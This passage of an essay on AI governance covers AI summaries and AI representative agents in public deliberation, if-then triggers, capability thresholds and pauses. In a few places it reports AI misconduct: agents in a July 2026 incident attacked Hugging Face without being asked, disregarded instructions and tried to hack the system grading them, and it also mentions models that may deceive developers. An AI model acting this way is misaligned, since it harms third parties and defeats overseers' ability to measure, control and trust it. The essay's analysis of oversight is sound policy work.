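However, chatbots tend to agree with their users, and research that Enríquez and colleagues cite found that flattering chatbots made people more extreme and more certain. The participants thought those chatbots were unbiased, so organisers can't rely on satisfaction surveys to tell whether the preparation helped.

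### Who writes the summary

When thousands of people contribute, almost nobody reads everything, so the decision-maker relies on a summary. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that language models underrepresent minority opinions in summaries and that the order of the comments affects the result. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might group those 200 under "community impact" or leave them out. Human staff also simplify comments, but participants can ask them why they summarised the comments as they did.

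Models may also bring their own values. Gardels quotes Landemore on an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or more individualist than those of any society. A summary by such a model could make religious objections sound rarer or less reasonable than they were.

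Organisers can check for these faults without reading every comment. They could run the same comments through the system in several orders to see whether the summary changes, and have people read a random sample. At two minutes each, 15,000 comments would take 500 hours to read, while a sample of 600 would take 20. Weinberg proposes showing participants how the system classified their contributions so they can correct mistakes. He also wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and would bar the public use of tools that fail. These tests should be run in the months before an emergency. Reading the sample and making corrections would add perhaps a few days during one.

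A summary can accurately report what participants said and still not reflect the views of the wider public. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account, which left out people who avoid Claude, including those who object to AI altogether. Taiwan invited people by random text message, which was fairer, but fewer than 1% of the recipients sent a valid reply. About 88% of the Taiwanese participants had at least a college education, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of the country's workers. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, which does not correct for education.

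Recruiting more users of one chatbot does not solve this problem, because people who don't use it are still left out. Organisers can set quotas for education and attitudes to AI, and send people to the homes of those who don't answer messages. These steps take longer, so they limit how much time an online process can save. For a decision due within two weeks, a few hundred carefully chosen people would probably give a better answer than 80,000 volunteers.

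A different problem is that the company controls the whole process. Anthropic chose the questions, supplied the interviewer, sorted the answers with its own model and selected the quotations. It says the results help shape how it builds Claude and that it shares what it learns with policymakers. But a company that runs every stage can leave out the question of whether it should stop training its next model, and the public would not notice. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call this kind of exercise "citizenwashing", or using public participation to make a firm's pursuit of profit look democratic.

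According to Gardels, Landemore replies that the companies can reach people nobody else can. OpenAI's ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and she thinks no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, points out that Meta's forums with Stanford have grown into a programme shared by several companies. Sharing it would make it harder for one firm to control the questions, but Oleart and Palomo Hernández also distrust academics who work closely with the industry.

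A company could show its users the invitation without controlling the process if an independent body wrote the questions, drew the sample and ran the analysis on open-source software. Oleart and Palomo Hernández would still object that such processes bypass parties, unions and social movements, but that objection applies to citizens' assemblies however quickly they work.

The independence of the AI used in a deliberation would matter most in crunch time. If staff suspected an AI system of working against them, and the company asked the public whether to keep using it, that system should not interview the participants or summarise their answers. The organisers would need another model they had already tested, or enough people to do the interviews and summaries themselves.

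## AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf

Software that translates, summarises or moderates can shorten a deliberation, but people still have to attend. An AI representative is an agent that learns a person's views and argues for them in a discussion, so the person does not have to attend.

Organisers can interview people months ahead, so only the agents' discussion, which takes minutes, has to fit inside the decision window. Organisers can also rerun the discussion whenever the evidence changes. If a company with a ten-day window learned something new on the eighth day, it could rerun it on the ninth.

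Agents could also read material that companies and governments will not show the public. For example, AI representatives running on OpenAI's own computers could have discussed the security logs before the company restarted training in October 2026 without telling the public. Anthis and colleagues give access to private information as one of their main reasons for developing such agents. They also hope the agents would let people contribute to far more discussions, including technical ones that people would otherwise need training to join.

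In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that reads each proposed law and votes according to its owner's preferences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues more cautiously that agents informed of their users' preferences could take part in public processes for them, and so widen the range of views lawmakers hear.

### From interview to policy

Anthis and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind published the most detailed test in November 2026. Their "pluralistic agents" divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and biological research, for example, the priorities are developer accountability, scientific freedom, medical innovation and tight restrictions. They tried one version with people.

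1. An agent asks the person how to divide the money, then asks two follow-up questions, one at a time.
2. The agent joins a text chat with four others. All of them use aliases, and each sends one short message per round.
3. After the first round, a separate agent called the Policy Writer, which represents nobody, drafts a policy with a percentage for each priority.
4. The agents respond to the draft and the Policy Writer revises it, usually moving at least one priority by ten percentage points or more.
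5. After the third round, the Policy Writer issues the final version.

Equal turns and aliases are meant to stop confident or high-status people from dominating. The agents must not attribute views to people who never expressed them. They may change the position they argue for if the discussion disproves a person's reasons, but they may not accept or reject a proposal on that person's behalf. Nobody votes on the final policy, so it reflects the Policy Writer's judgment of what the agents said.

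The researchers turned to budgets because open-ended drafting produced agreement too easily. In 1,000 earlier discussions, agents representing simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it in 69% of other groups' policies, so much of the satisfaction came from rules that almost everybody liked. For instance, over 900 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some kinds of action. Deciding whether to restart a training run is more like deciding the budget, because someone has to lose.

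### Which agents had more influence

The main budget experiment had 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people. Anthis and colleagues measured how close each final budget was to what a person wanted. They added up the differences across the four priorities, halved the total and subtracted it from 100. Suppose someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20. The differences add up to 20, so the similarity score is 90.

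Agents gained influence when the people they represented told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. Stating the person's preferred percentages also helped, though exaggerating them helped less than stating them accurately. Later speakers had more influence than earlier ones. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. Whether an agent used step-by-step logic or emotional appeals made no detectable difference. This raises doubts about whether the method lets good arguments win, although a logical style does not guarantee a good argument.

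A second experiment, which used only Google's Gemini models, measured the size of these effects. Final budgets were on average 75.0% similar to a represented person's wishes, about six points higher than the 68.8% for groups on the same topic where that person had no agent. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points. If that effect is steady, a person who discovered it and asked for 100-word messages instead of five-word ones could gain about 3.4 more points, over half the gain from having an agent at all.

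Organisers can prevent some of this by fixing the length of messages and giving everyone the same model. If speaking last is an advantage, they could also use the agents' speed to run the same discussion 50 times with the speaking order shuffled, then average the budgets. They can't do this with a human jury because its members would remember the previous discussion.

### What people thought of it

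Anthis and colleagues then tried the system with 746 people in the United States, recruited online to match the population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order. In one, an agent represented them. In another, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself. In the third, which the researchers call direct discussion, participants took part themselves.

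Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. Agents did less well on the other satisfaction measures. The first two columns of figures in the table are in standard deviations, and the 58% and 40% are calculated from them.

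| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness, questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance. People generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and they preferred agents that pushed harder for them. One participant complained that "my agent was steamrolled". About 80% were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

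However, in the "direct discussion", one person chatted with four AI agents playing other members of the public, so the experiment cannot show how AI representatives compare with a citizens' jury. Some participants also found it hard to keep up with the chat. When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans, half preferred that discussion and half preferred agents.

Participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their answers moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points with direct discussion and 13.9 with agents, so people seem to reconsider almost as much when an agent speaks for them. But some of the movement may come from answering the same question twice. The participants also followed the process closely enough to rate it while it was running, which people whose agents attend hundreds of discussions would not do.

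Anthis and colleagues did not test agents on confidential material or highly technical questions, the two uses that matter most for urgent decisions about AI. Their topics, such as deepfakes and AI in schools, required no confidential material and little technical knowledge. The experiment only shows that people find agents tolerable on topics the public can deliberate on itself, though agents may also be useful on topics it cannot.

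### Whether agents represent their users

People may feel well represented by an agent that would get their views wrong on another question. *Habermolt* describes a stricter standard from Jarrett and colleagues, which is that a group of agents should reach the same collective outcome as the people would have reached themselves.

Researchers can test a weaker version of this by predicting choices people have already made. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo used data from Brazilian volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. They trained six language models on some of the choices and used them to predict others. According to a 2026 text with the same title, the models did better than assuming that people always prefer the proposals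 of the candidate closest to their own politics.

This shows that a model can learn more about a person than which side they are on. But the rule is easy to beat because many voters disagree with their own candidate about something. The volunteers were also choosing between familiar kinds of policy, and presidential manifestos contain no close counterpart to the question of whether to keep using an AI system that may be deceiving its developers.

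*Habermolt* reports on a working platform whose agents interview users, keep a written memory of their views and join discussions at regular intervals without asking the users. The agents' opinions sounded alike. On a scale of textual similarity where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive.

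This probably happens because an agent that knows little about its user's view of a topic falls back on its model's default opinion. A hundred agents may then all give the same model's opinion. Discussion can make this worse. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's default views during a debate. Using several models may not be enough, because opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another as those from the platform's own agents. Interviewing people about the topic itself seems to help more, although *Habermolt* had only 33 opinions based on such interviews.

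If organisers have to hold these interviews after the question arises, the process may take a day or two instead of minutes. It may take only that long because each interview is short and thousands can happen at once. That delay would be reasonable for better representation if the decision could wait two weeks, but if it had to be made within two hours, organisers would have to use what the agents already know.

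Users can correct their agents on the platform, but only eight of 91 had ever revised an opinion that an agent submitted for them. A correction changes only what the agent does next, so the mistake remains in discussions the agent has already joined.

The discussions also often produced vague statements. Two AI judges rated how easily a policymaker could act on them, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 1.5 and 2.2. A single model told to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9, but the judges disagreed sharply about whether its statements represented the users. A company with a day to decide would have little use for a statement that everyone accepts because it doesn't commit them to anything.

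### Extending public values to new cases

AI agents could represent values that the public has agreed on, rather than individuals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for regulation that has to keep up with AI. In its hypothetical example, a powerful company's AI system obtains permits for a construction project and displaces many people before they can respond democratically. AI agents acting for the public would negotiate limits on the project as quickly as the company's system could apply for permits.

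The agents would need to know people's reasons as well as their past preferences. Edelman and colleagues suggest using a "moral graph", a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. An AI interviewer asks people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If someone starts with a position like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", the interviewer asks further questions to find out what they think matters in the situation, such as whether the girl can talk to trusted mentors with more life experience.

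The method records these considerations as values. Participants then judge whether a person in that situation would become wiser by following one value rather than another. Each judgment adds a link to the graph, and software uses the links to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

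For a new case, agents would look up the relevant values in the graph, work out what they imply and give a justification that outsiders can audit. Like standing principles, the graph settles questions of value in advance, but an AI system rather than an official would interpret it.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of work is still mostly theoretical. They ask whether moral graphs can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations, what anyone could prove about the results, and how agents could stay legitimate while acting too fast for humans to oversee them. The last question is close to the original objection, with an AI system in place of the executives. Edelman and colleagues criticise other methods for assuming that people's preferences stay the same, but a moral graph also goes out of date unless people keep revisiting it. A value that helps a chatbot talk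 to a frightened teenager may also be of very little help in deciding whether to restart a training run.

### Reconsideration and consent

When agents deliberate on people's behalf, the agents exchange reasons, but the people may learn nothing and never reconsider their views. Anthis and colleagues' agents can change position if the discussion undermines a person's reasons, but that change is a prediction of how the person would respond. The person might instead have kept the same view out of stubbornness or found a different reason for it.

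Researchers could test these predictions by letting agents discuss a question, then giving the people they represent the same evidence and several days to discuss it with one another. If the agents usually changed position in the same direction as the people, they would be useful in an emergency, even if the people they represent had not deliberated. *Habermolt* leaves open whether delegated deliberation can change users' minds at all. A user might reconsider after reading the agents' final statement, but it would be hard to tell whether the statement was the cause.

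Consent is a separate problem. Someone who spends ten minutes answering questions about AI and privacy has not agreed to a position on whether a company should keep using a model it distrusts. Voters don't know what crises a politician will face either, but they can judge the politician's character, follow what he or she does and vote for somebody else next time. A person whose agent speaks in a confidential meeting may never find out what it said.

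The agent could have a narrower mandate, speaking only on subjects its user has listed and staying silent on anything else. *Habermolt*'s agents already join a discussion only when they judge that they have enough information about the user's views, although the similarity of their opinions suggests that they join too readily. Decision-makers could also learn from abstentions. If 70 of 100 agents abstained because they had no basis for a view, nobody could honestly claim that the public supported the decision.

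### Who checks a secret discussion

In a confidential discussion, the company would probably supply the evidence, the computers and perhaps the model. It could then change the outcome without falsifying any interviews. Anthis and colleagues' agents receive a score from 1 to 10 for cooperativeness, and those with low scores have more influence. A company that wanted an easy approval could reduce the influence of people who favoured caution by giving all their agents high scores, and the transcript would look like a polite discussion.

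Secrecy also excludes the person best placed to notice an agent's mistakes. Anthis and colleagues allow an agent to mention information it will share with the person it represents. In a confidential discussion, the agent could share nothing with that person, so the person could not correct it.

As a safeguard, an independent body could hold the interviews, choose the models and set the instructions before any decision arises. It could also repeat the discussion on another company's model to see whether the result changes. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 might confirm that the agents received the relevant evidence and not a flattering selection.

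A few of the represented people, chosen by lot and sworn to secrecy, could also read the transcript and say whether their agents represented their views. But if a company can trust ten citizens with the transcript, it could probably show them the evidence and let them deliberate themselves. Confidentiality is therefore a weaker reason for using agents than it first appears. Agents would still have an advantage if the decision was due within hours, needed hundreds of viewpoints, or involved material too dangerous to show even ten more people.

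### Keeping language models at arm's length

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should have no role in formal democratic decisions. They judge such systems by six things democracy provides: equal standing, control over those in power, a chance to take part in political life, peaceful settlement of conflicts, opportunities to change one's mind, and decisions that draw on many people's knowledge.

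Lazar and Manuali accept that agents might track people's preferences better than many politicians do, and even that "the experiment is worth running". But nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent, and people who never meet their opponents lose the chance to see a question from the other side. Lazar and Manuali think seeing the other side is valuable in itself and makes compromise easier. They doubt that agents would think as diversely as the people they represent, and *Habermolt*'s results give some support to this. They also doubt that agents would replace the political visionaries who propose things nobody had yet thought of wanting.

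Lazar and Manuali are most concerned about the losing side. After an ordinary vote, losers can see the count and understand why they lost. When a language model combines people's views, nobody can inspect the procedure or be sure of reproducing it, and high stakes give people a reason to tamper with it. Lazar and Manuali discuss an experiment on abortion policy in which 84% of participants thought the statement an AI assigned them captured their view very well. The other 16% were dissatisfied even in a study, and Lazar and Manuali expect people to be harder to please when the result affects their lives. The same doubt applies to the fairness ratings from the 746 participants, who were dividing an imaginary budget.

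Enríquez and colleagues would also confine AI to helping citizens deliberate. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) takes a position in between. It recommends simpler algorithms, even if they work less well, because systems like language models could undermine the legitimacy of important decisions, but it accepts such systems more readily for frequent, low-stakes ones. That leniency does little for urgent choices about advanced AI, which are rare and have very high stakes.

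Defenders of AI representatives can reply that Lazar and Manuali are comparing them with a vote among citizens, but nobody is offering citizens a vote on what an AI company does in the next two days. The realistic alternative is that a handful of executives decide, and the people they decide against cannot inspect their reasoning either. Agents might force the executives to hear objections that nobody in the room would otherwise raise, though the decision would still not be democratic.

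Organisers could also answer part of the complaint about losers by letting each agent vote on a short list of options, such as restarting, delaying or abandoning a training run, instead of leaving the result to a Policy Writer. Anyone could then check the count. The agents' reasons would remain opaque, but human voters do not have to explain their votes either. Voting this way would require people to give their agents the power to accept and reject proposals, a power that Anthis and colleagues deliberately withheld.

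How much the agents' conclusion should count is harder to settle. If it is only advice, at level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, it stays outside the formal decision and avoids most of Lazar and Manuali's objection, but it does almost nothing to limit the company's power. If it binds the company, people must live with a decision that none of them made or perhaps even knew about. One compromise would be to let the agents delay a decision but not make it. If two-thirds of them opposed restarting a training run, the company would have to wait until a human jury had considered the question.

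## Triggers agreed in advance, and the pauses they start

If AI representatives could delay a restart until a jury had considered it, the parties would have to agree beforehand on what starts the delay, how long it lasts and who can end it. A company or government that accepts such an agreement, called a trigger, gives up some freedom to decide later, when stopping may be expensive and rivals may be close behind.

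### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts:

1. An indicator, which is the thing people measure, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.
2. A threshold, the value of the indicator that starts the action.
3. Somebody who measures it, such as the company, an outside evaluator or a government institute.
4. Somebody who must act.
5. A default action, which goes ahead unless somebody with the authority to stop it does so.
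6. A rule about who may lift the action, and on what grounds.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some research and tells the other developers, who pause related work. The developers then study the capability, add precautions and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In the loosest version the pauses are voluntary and depend on public pressure, while in the strictest the law requires both the tests and the pause.

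Evaluators need money and access. The American government's institute for testing advanced AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit would have better access than most outsiders. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows the practices it claims to, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

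The default action matters most for public deliberation. If a company may continue until the public objects, the public has to finish deliberating before the decision window closes. Requiring the company to stop until the public has reported removes this time gap, because the window stays open during the deliberation and the company has to wait. However, opponents of a technology could then block it by never finishing, unless the public process had a deadline.

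### Canaries, if-then commitments and red lines

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed early warning signs for AI, called canaries after the birds miners used to detect bad air. Experts would list milestones in AI research and diagram which ones lead to which. A milestone that leads to many others is a good canary. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted these warnings partly for democratic reasons. The warnings would give people time to influence a technology through participatory assessments before its effects became too large to govern, but they would not oblige anyone to act.

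An if-then commitment obliges a company to act when an agreed trigger is reached. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, Holden Karnofsky gives the form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". The company also commits to delaying deployment if it needs more time to put the mitigations in place. By the time the paper came out, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks along these lines, and 16 companies had said they intended to have one by early 2025.

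People can agree to such a commitment without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both accept that a company should protect a model from theft once the model can design biological weapons. This makes triggers a suitable subject for a citizens' assembly, whose members would otherwise have to choose between rival forecasts. But companies wrote most of the early commitments themselves, and the public, whom Cremer and Whittlestone wanted to warn, had no part in what happened next.

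In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines, which are limits that nobody may cross. *Red lines* sets a deadline of the end of 2026 and asks for limits that are clear, verifiable and backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms", but does not specify the limits. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* mentions an earlier statement, signed by many of the same people, that called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test).

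Whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have crossed an agreed line depends on how the line was worded. OpenAI's agents attacked a target that nobody had asked them to attack, so a ban on autonomous cyberattacks would seem to cover it. But Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal, so a line defined by the size of the losses would not have been crossed. An assembly could choose a definition before an incident gave anyone a reason to prefer the looser one.

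### How early a trigger must fire

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If institutions cannot act faster, someone has to prompt them early enough, and a simple formula shows how early that is.

Suppose a capability doubles every d days. It will be at half the dangerous level d days before it becomes dangerous, and at a quarter of that level 2d days before. If a deliberation takes D days, the trigger must therefore fire when the capability reaches

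2^(−D/d)

of the dangerous level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later gave figures of about four months. The table uses both rates, with the OECD's average durations and 12 weeks of preparation where the row includes it.

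| Process | Weeks | Threshold, 89-day doubling | Threshold, four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, meetings only | 7 | 68% | 76% |
| Jury with preparation | 19 | 35% | 47% |
| Assembly, meetings only | 47 | 8%, or 1/13 | 15%, or 1/6.5 |
| Assembly with preparation | 59 | 4% | 10% |

A jury whose preparation is complete can wait until AI is two thirds to three quarters of the way to the dangerous level. If the jury still has to be prepared, the process must start when AI is between a third and a half of the way there. An Irish-style assembly has to start when AI seems nowhere near that level.

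Other delays also count towards D. If evaluators test models every 30 days, a model may pass the threshold 30 days before anyone notices. The company or government then needs time to respond to the recommendations. If a test detects only half of what a model can do, the trigger fires one doubling time late.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. Suppose organisers set a threshold for a 19-week jury assuming a doubling time of four months, but it turns out to be 89 days. They would have about 14 weeks, so the jury would report about five weeks late.

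Capability also rises in steps, because companies release models one at a time. METR estimated a task length of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor. A step that large could take AI from below a jury's threshold to above the dangerous level in a single release. For short processes, it is safer to tie the trigger to an event the company can foresee, such as the start of a large training run.

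Task length is only an indirect measure of danger. A model that can do a month of programming is not dangerous for that reason alone, and a less capable model may be dangerous if it ignores instructions and has access to the wrong systems. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents in the July attack could have caused a catastrophe if they had disregarded their instructions in the same way but been more capable. A good trigger would therefore track how models behave as well as what they can do, but nobody has shown that misbehaviour follows a steady trend.

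Earlier triggers raise more false alarms. With a threshold at 1/13 of the dangerous level, the capability has to double almost four more times before it becomes dangerous, and progress could stall before then. Experts may also have misjudged the dangerous level. How much a false alarm matters depends on what it starts. An unnecessary pause could cost a company a great deal of money and reduce its lead, while a jury that proves unnecessary costs far less and its conclusions might be useful later.

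### How company thresholds have fared

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause by the more careful company may put a less careful one in front. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a commitment that lapses when rivals are close does not apply when people most expected to need it.

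Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that, according to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay and the company would extend it if he and his colleagues were not satisfied with their progress by January. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The pause was useful, but because no trigger started it, nobody outside the company can rely on another.

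OpenAI kept to a threshold it had set in advance. Under its April 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, though it could have been tempted to deny this, and applied the stricter rule.

Reaching the threshold did not require OpenAI to ask anyone's permission, wait for a fixed period or consult the public. The company judged that its safeguards were good enough and released the model within a month. That judgment was partly technical, but it also meant deciding how much doubt to accept. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute finds "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate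 for substantially more capable systems. When specialists are this unsure, the public has a good claim to a say in how much evidence is enough.

METR considers measurements of this indicator above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at 16 hours or more. If the dangerous level is tasks that would take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, the trigger for a jury with preparation would be at 57 or 75 hours, depending on the doubling time. METR could not tell reliably whether a model had reached either. The triggers for a full assembly with preparation would be at about six or 15 hours, which METR can measure. Leading models had passed both by the spring of 2026, so on these assumptions the time to convene an assembly passed unnoticed.

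OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a different indicator, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower numbers mean better predictions. Companies would set successive capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic version of the scale, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. He wants companies to agree on a common ceiling and stay below it until they can monitor their models better.

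Perplexity changes smoothly, so people might see a threshold approaching. But each company tests on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models improved. For this reason, Pachocki's essay recommends combining several measures. A citizens' jury could add little to the choice between a threshold of 0.68 and one of 0.70, but it could decide what companies must show before they go further.

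### When thresholds move

Companies can also game or rewrite a threshold as they approach it. *Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing AI development if models appeared to behave deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have now met or nearly met every condition on the list, and that companies should therefore pause.

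Nobody made those commitments, and it is easy to pick the conditions in hindsight. People may also have learned something since 2020. When a weak model deceives its testers clumsily, the behaviour is less alarming than it sounded in the abstract, so moving the threshold could be reasonable. But a company under commercial pressure would give the same explanation.

The timing of a change and who makes it help show whether the change reflects learning or convenience. A rule could let the company tighten a threshold at once but require six months' notice before loosening one. It could also require any loosening to be approved by a citizens' jury that hears from the company and from critics. Six months is enough time even for a jury that takes 19 weeks. This is one of the few uses of public deliberation in which slowness is useful, because it prevents the company from loosening a threshold as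 soon as it becomes inconvenient.

The models can also interfere with measurement. According to Amodei, the agents in the July incident tried to hack the system that graded them. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a low score means low capability. Secret tests and several independent evaluators would help, but they would make it harder for the public to check the result.

### Who convenes the public

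Under most of these triggers, companies, evaluators or regulators take the next step. The main exception is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The public has no such role in Amodei's waiting period, which a government agency could extend substantially, according to a passage Lifland quotes.

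| Trigger | What sets it off | Default action | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | OpenAI's tests and judgment | Safeguards during development as well as before release | OpenAI |
| Alaga and Schuett's scheme | A model fails agreed tests | Developers pause some work | Developers, after meeting safety thresholds |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | No use of it to improve later models for 60 to 90 days | It ends by itself, unless an agency extends it |
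| Pachocki's ceiling | Perplexity and other measures | Companies stay below the ceiling | Not settled, but only after companies can monitor models better |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nothing, since the ban applies at once | Nobody develops superintelligence | Depends on scientific consensus and public support |

The statement's signatories give the public a role at the end, when somebody wants to lift the ban. The public can take its time, because the ban stays in place until it agrees. But the signatories do not define strong public support. A poll would be quick, but a well-timed advertising campaign could easily manipulate it. A series of citizens' assemblies in different countries would better test considered support, but somebody would need a rule for what to do if they disagreed.

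OpenAI comes close to this idea when it says "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it proposes no process for reaching an answer.

At Level 4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, a binding democratic process begins automatically when a condition is met. This is the clearest description of a trigger that convenes the public at the start. None of the company thresholds in the table works this way. An authority could build such a trigger with a low threshold that convenes a jury and a higher one that starts a pause.

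In an invented case, the dangerous level is a task length of 100 hours. A 19-week jury begins work when a model reaches 35 hours, and training pauses at 80 hours if the jury has not yet reported. If task length doubles every 89 days, AI would go from 35 to 80 hours in about 15 weeks, and the company would have to pause for about four weeks while the jury finished. If it doubles every four months, the same growth would take almost 21 weeks, so the jury would report first and no pause would be needed. A false alarm at the early threshold does little harm, and the pause takes effect only when AI moves faster than the organisers expected. Someone would still have to be able to measure when a model reaches 35 hours.

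### What a pause of each length allows

A pause lengthens W, the decision window, and people have asked for pauses of very different lengths. In 2023 Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Amodei did not sign, and he still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

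By July 2026, many people inside the companies wanted at least the ability to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. The letter, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes an "option to buy time" and does not request an immediate slowdown. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said that companies might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

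In September Amodei went further and asked for slower progress now. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He also says slower progress would allow more time for "the necessary public deliberations". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of progress. Public deliberation is not one of the five, and Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

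The table assumes a decision window of two weeks and a public process that starts only when the window opens.

| Pause | Total time | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4 weeks | A quick consultation, or a jury that uses AI for preparation and runs without a hitch |
| Three months | 15 weeks | A six-week jury, with about nine weeks for the response |
| One year | 54 weeks | A 19-week jury or a typical six-month process, with time to repeat part of it |

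Two weeks is very little time for the public, although a company can do a lot with it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used its two-week pause to make its research environments more secure and to extend its monitoring. A pause of this length is suited to applying a principle that citizens have already settled. Three months is the shortest pause that gives a new jury a comfortable margin. A year is about five weeks too short for an Irish-style assembly with 12 weeks of preparation, unless the preparation starts before the pause.

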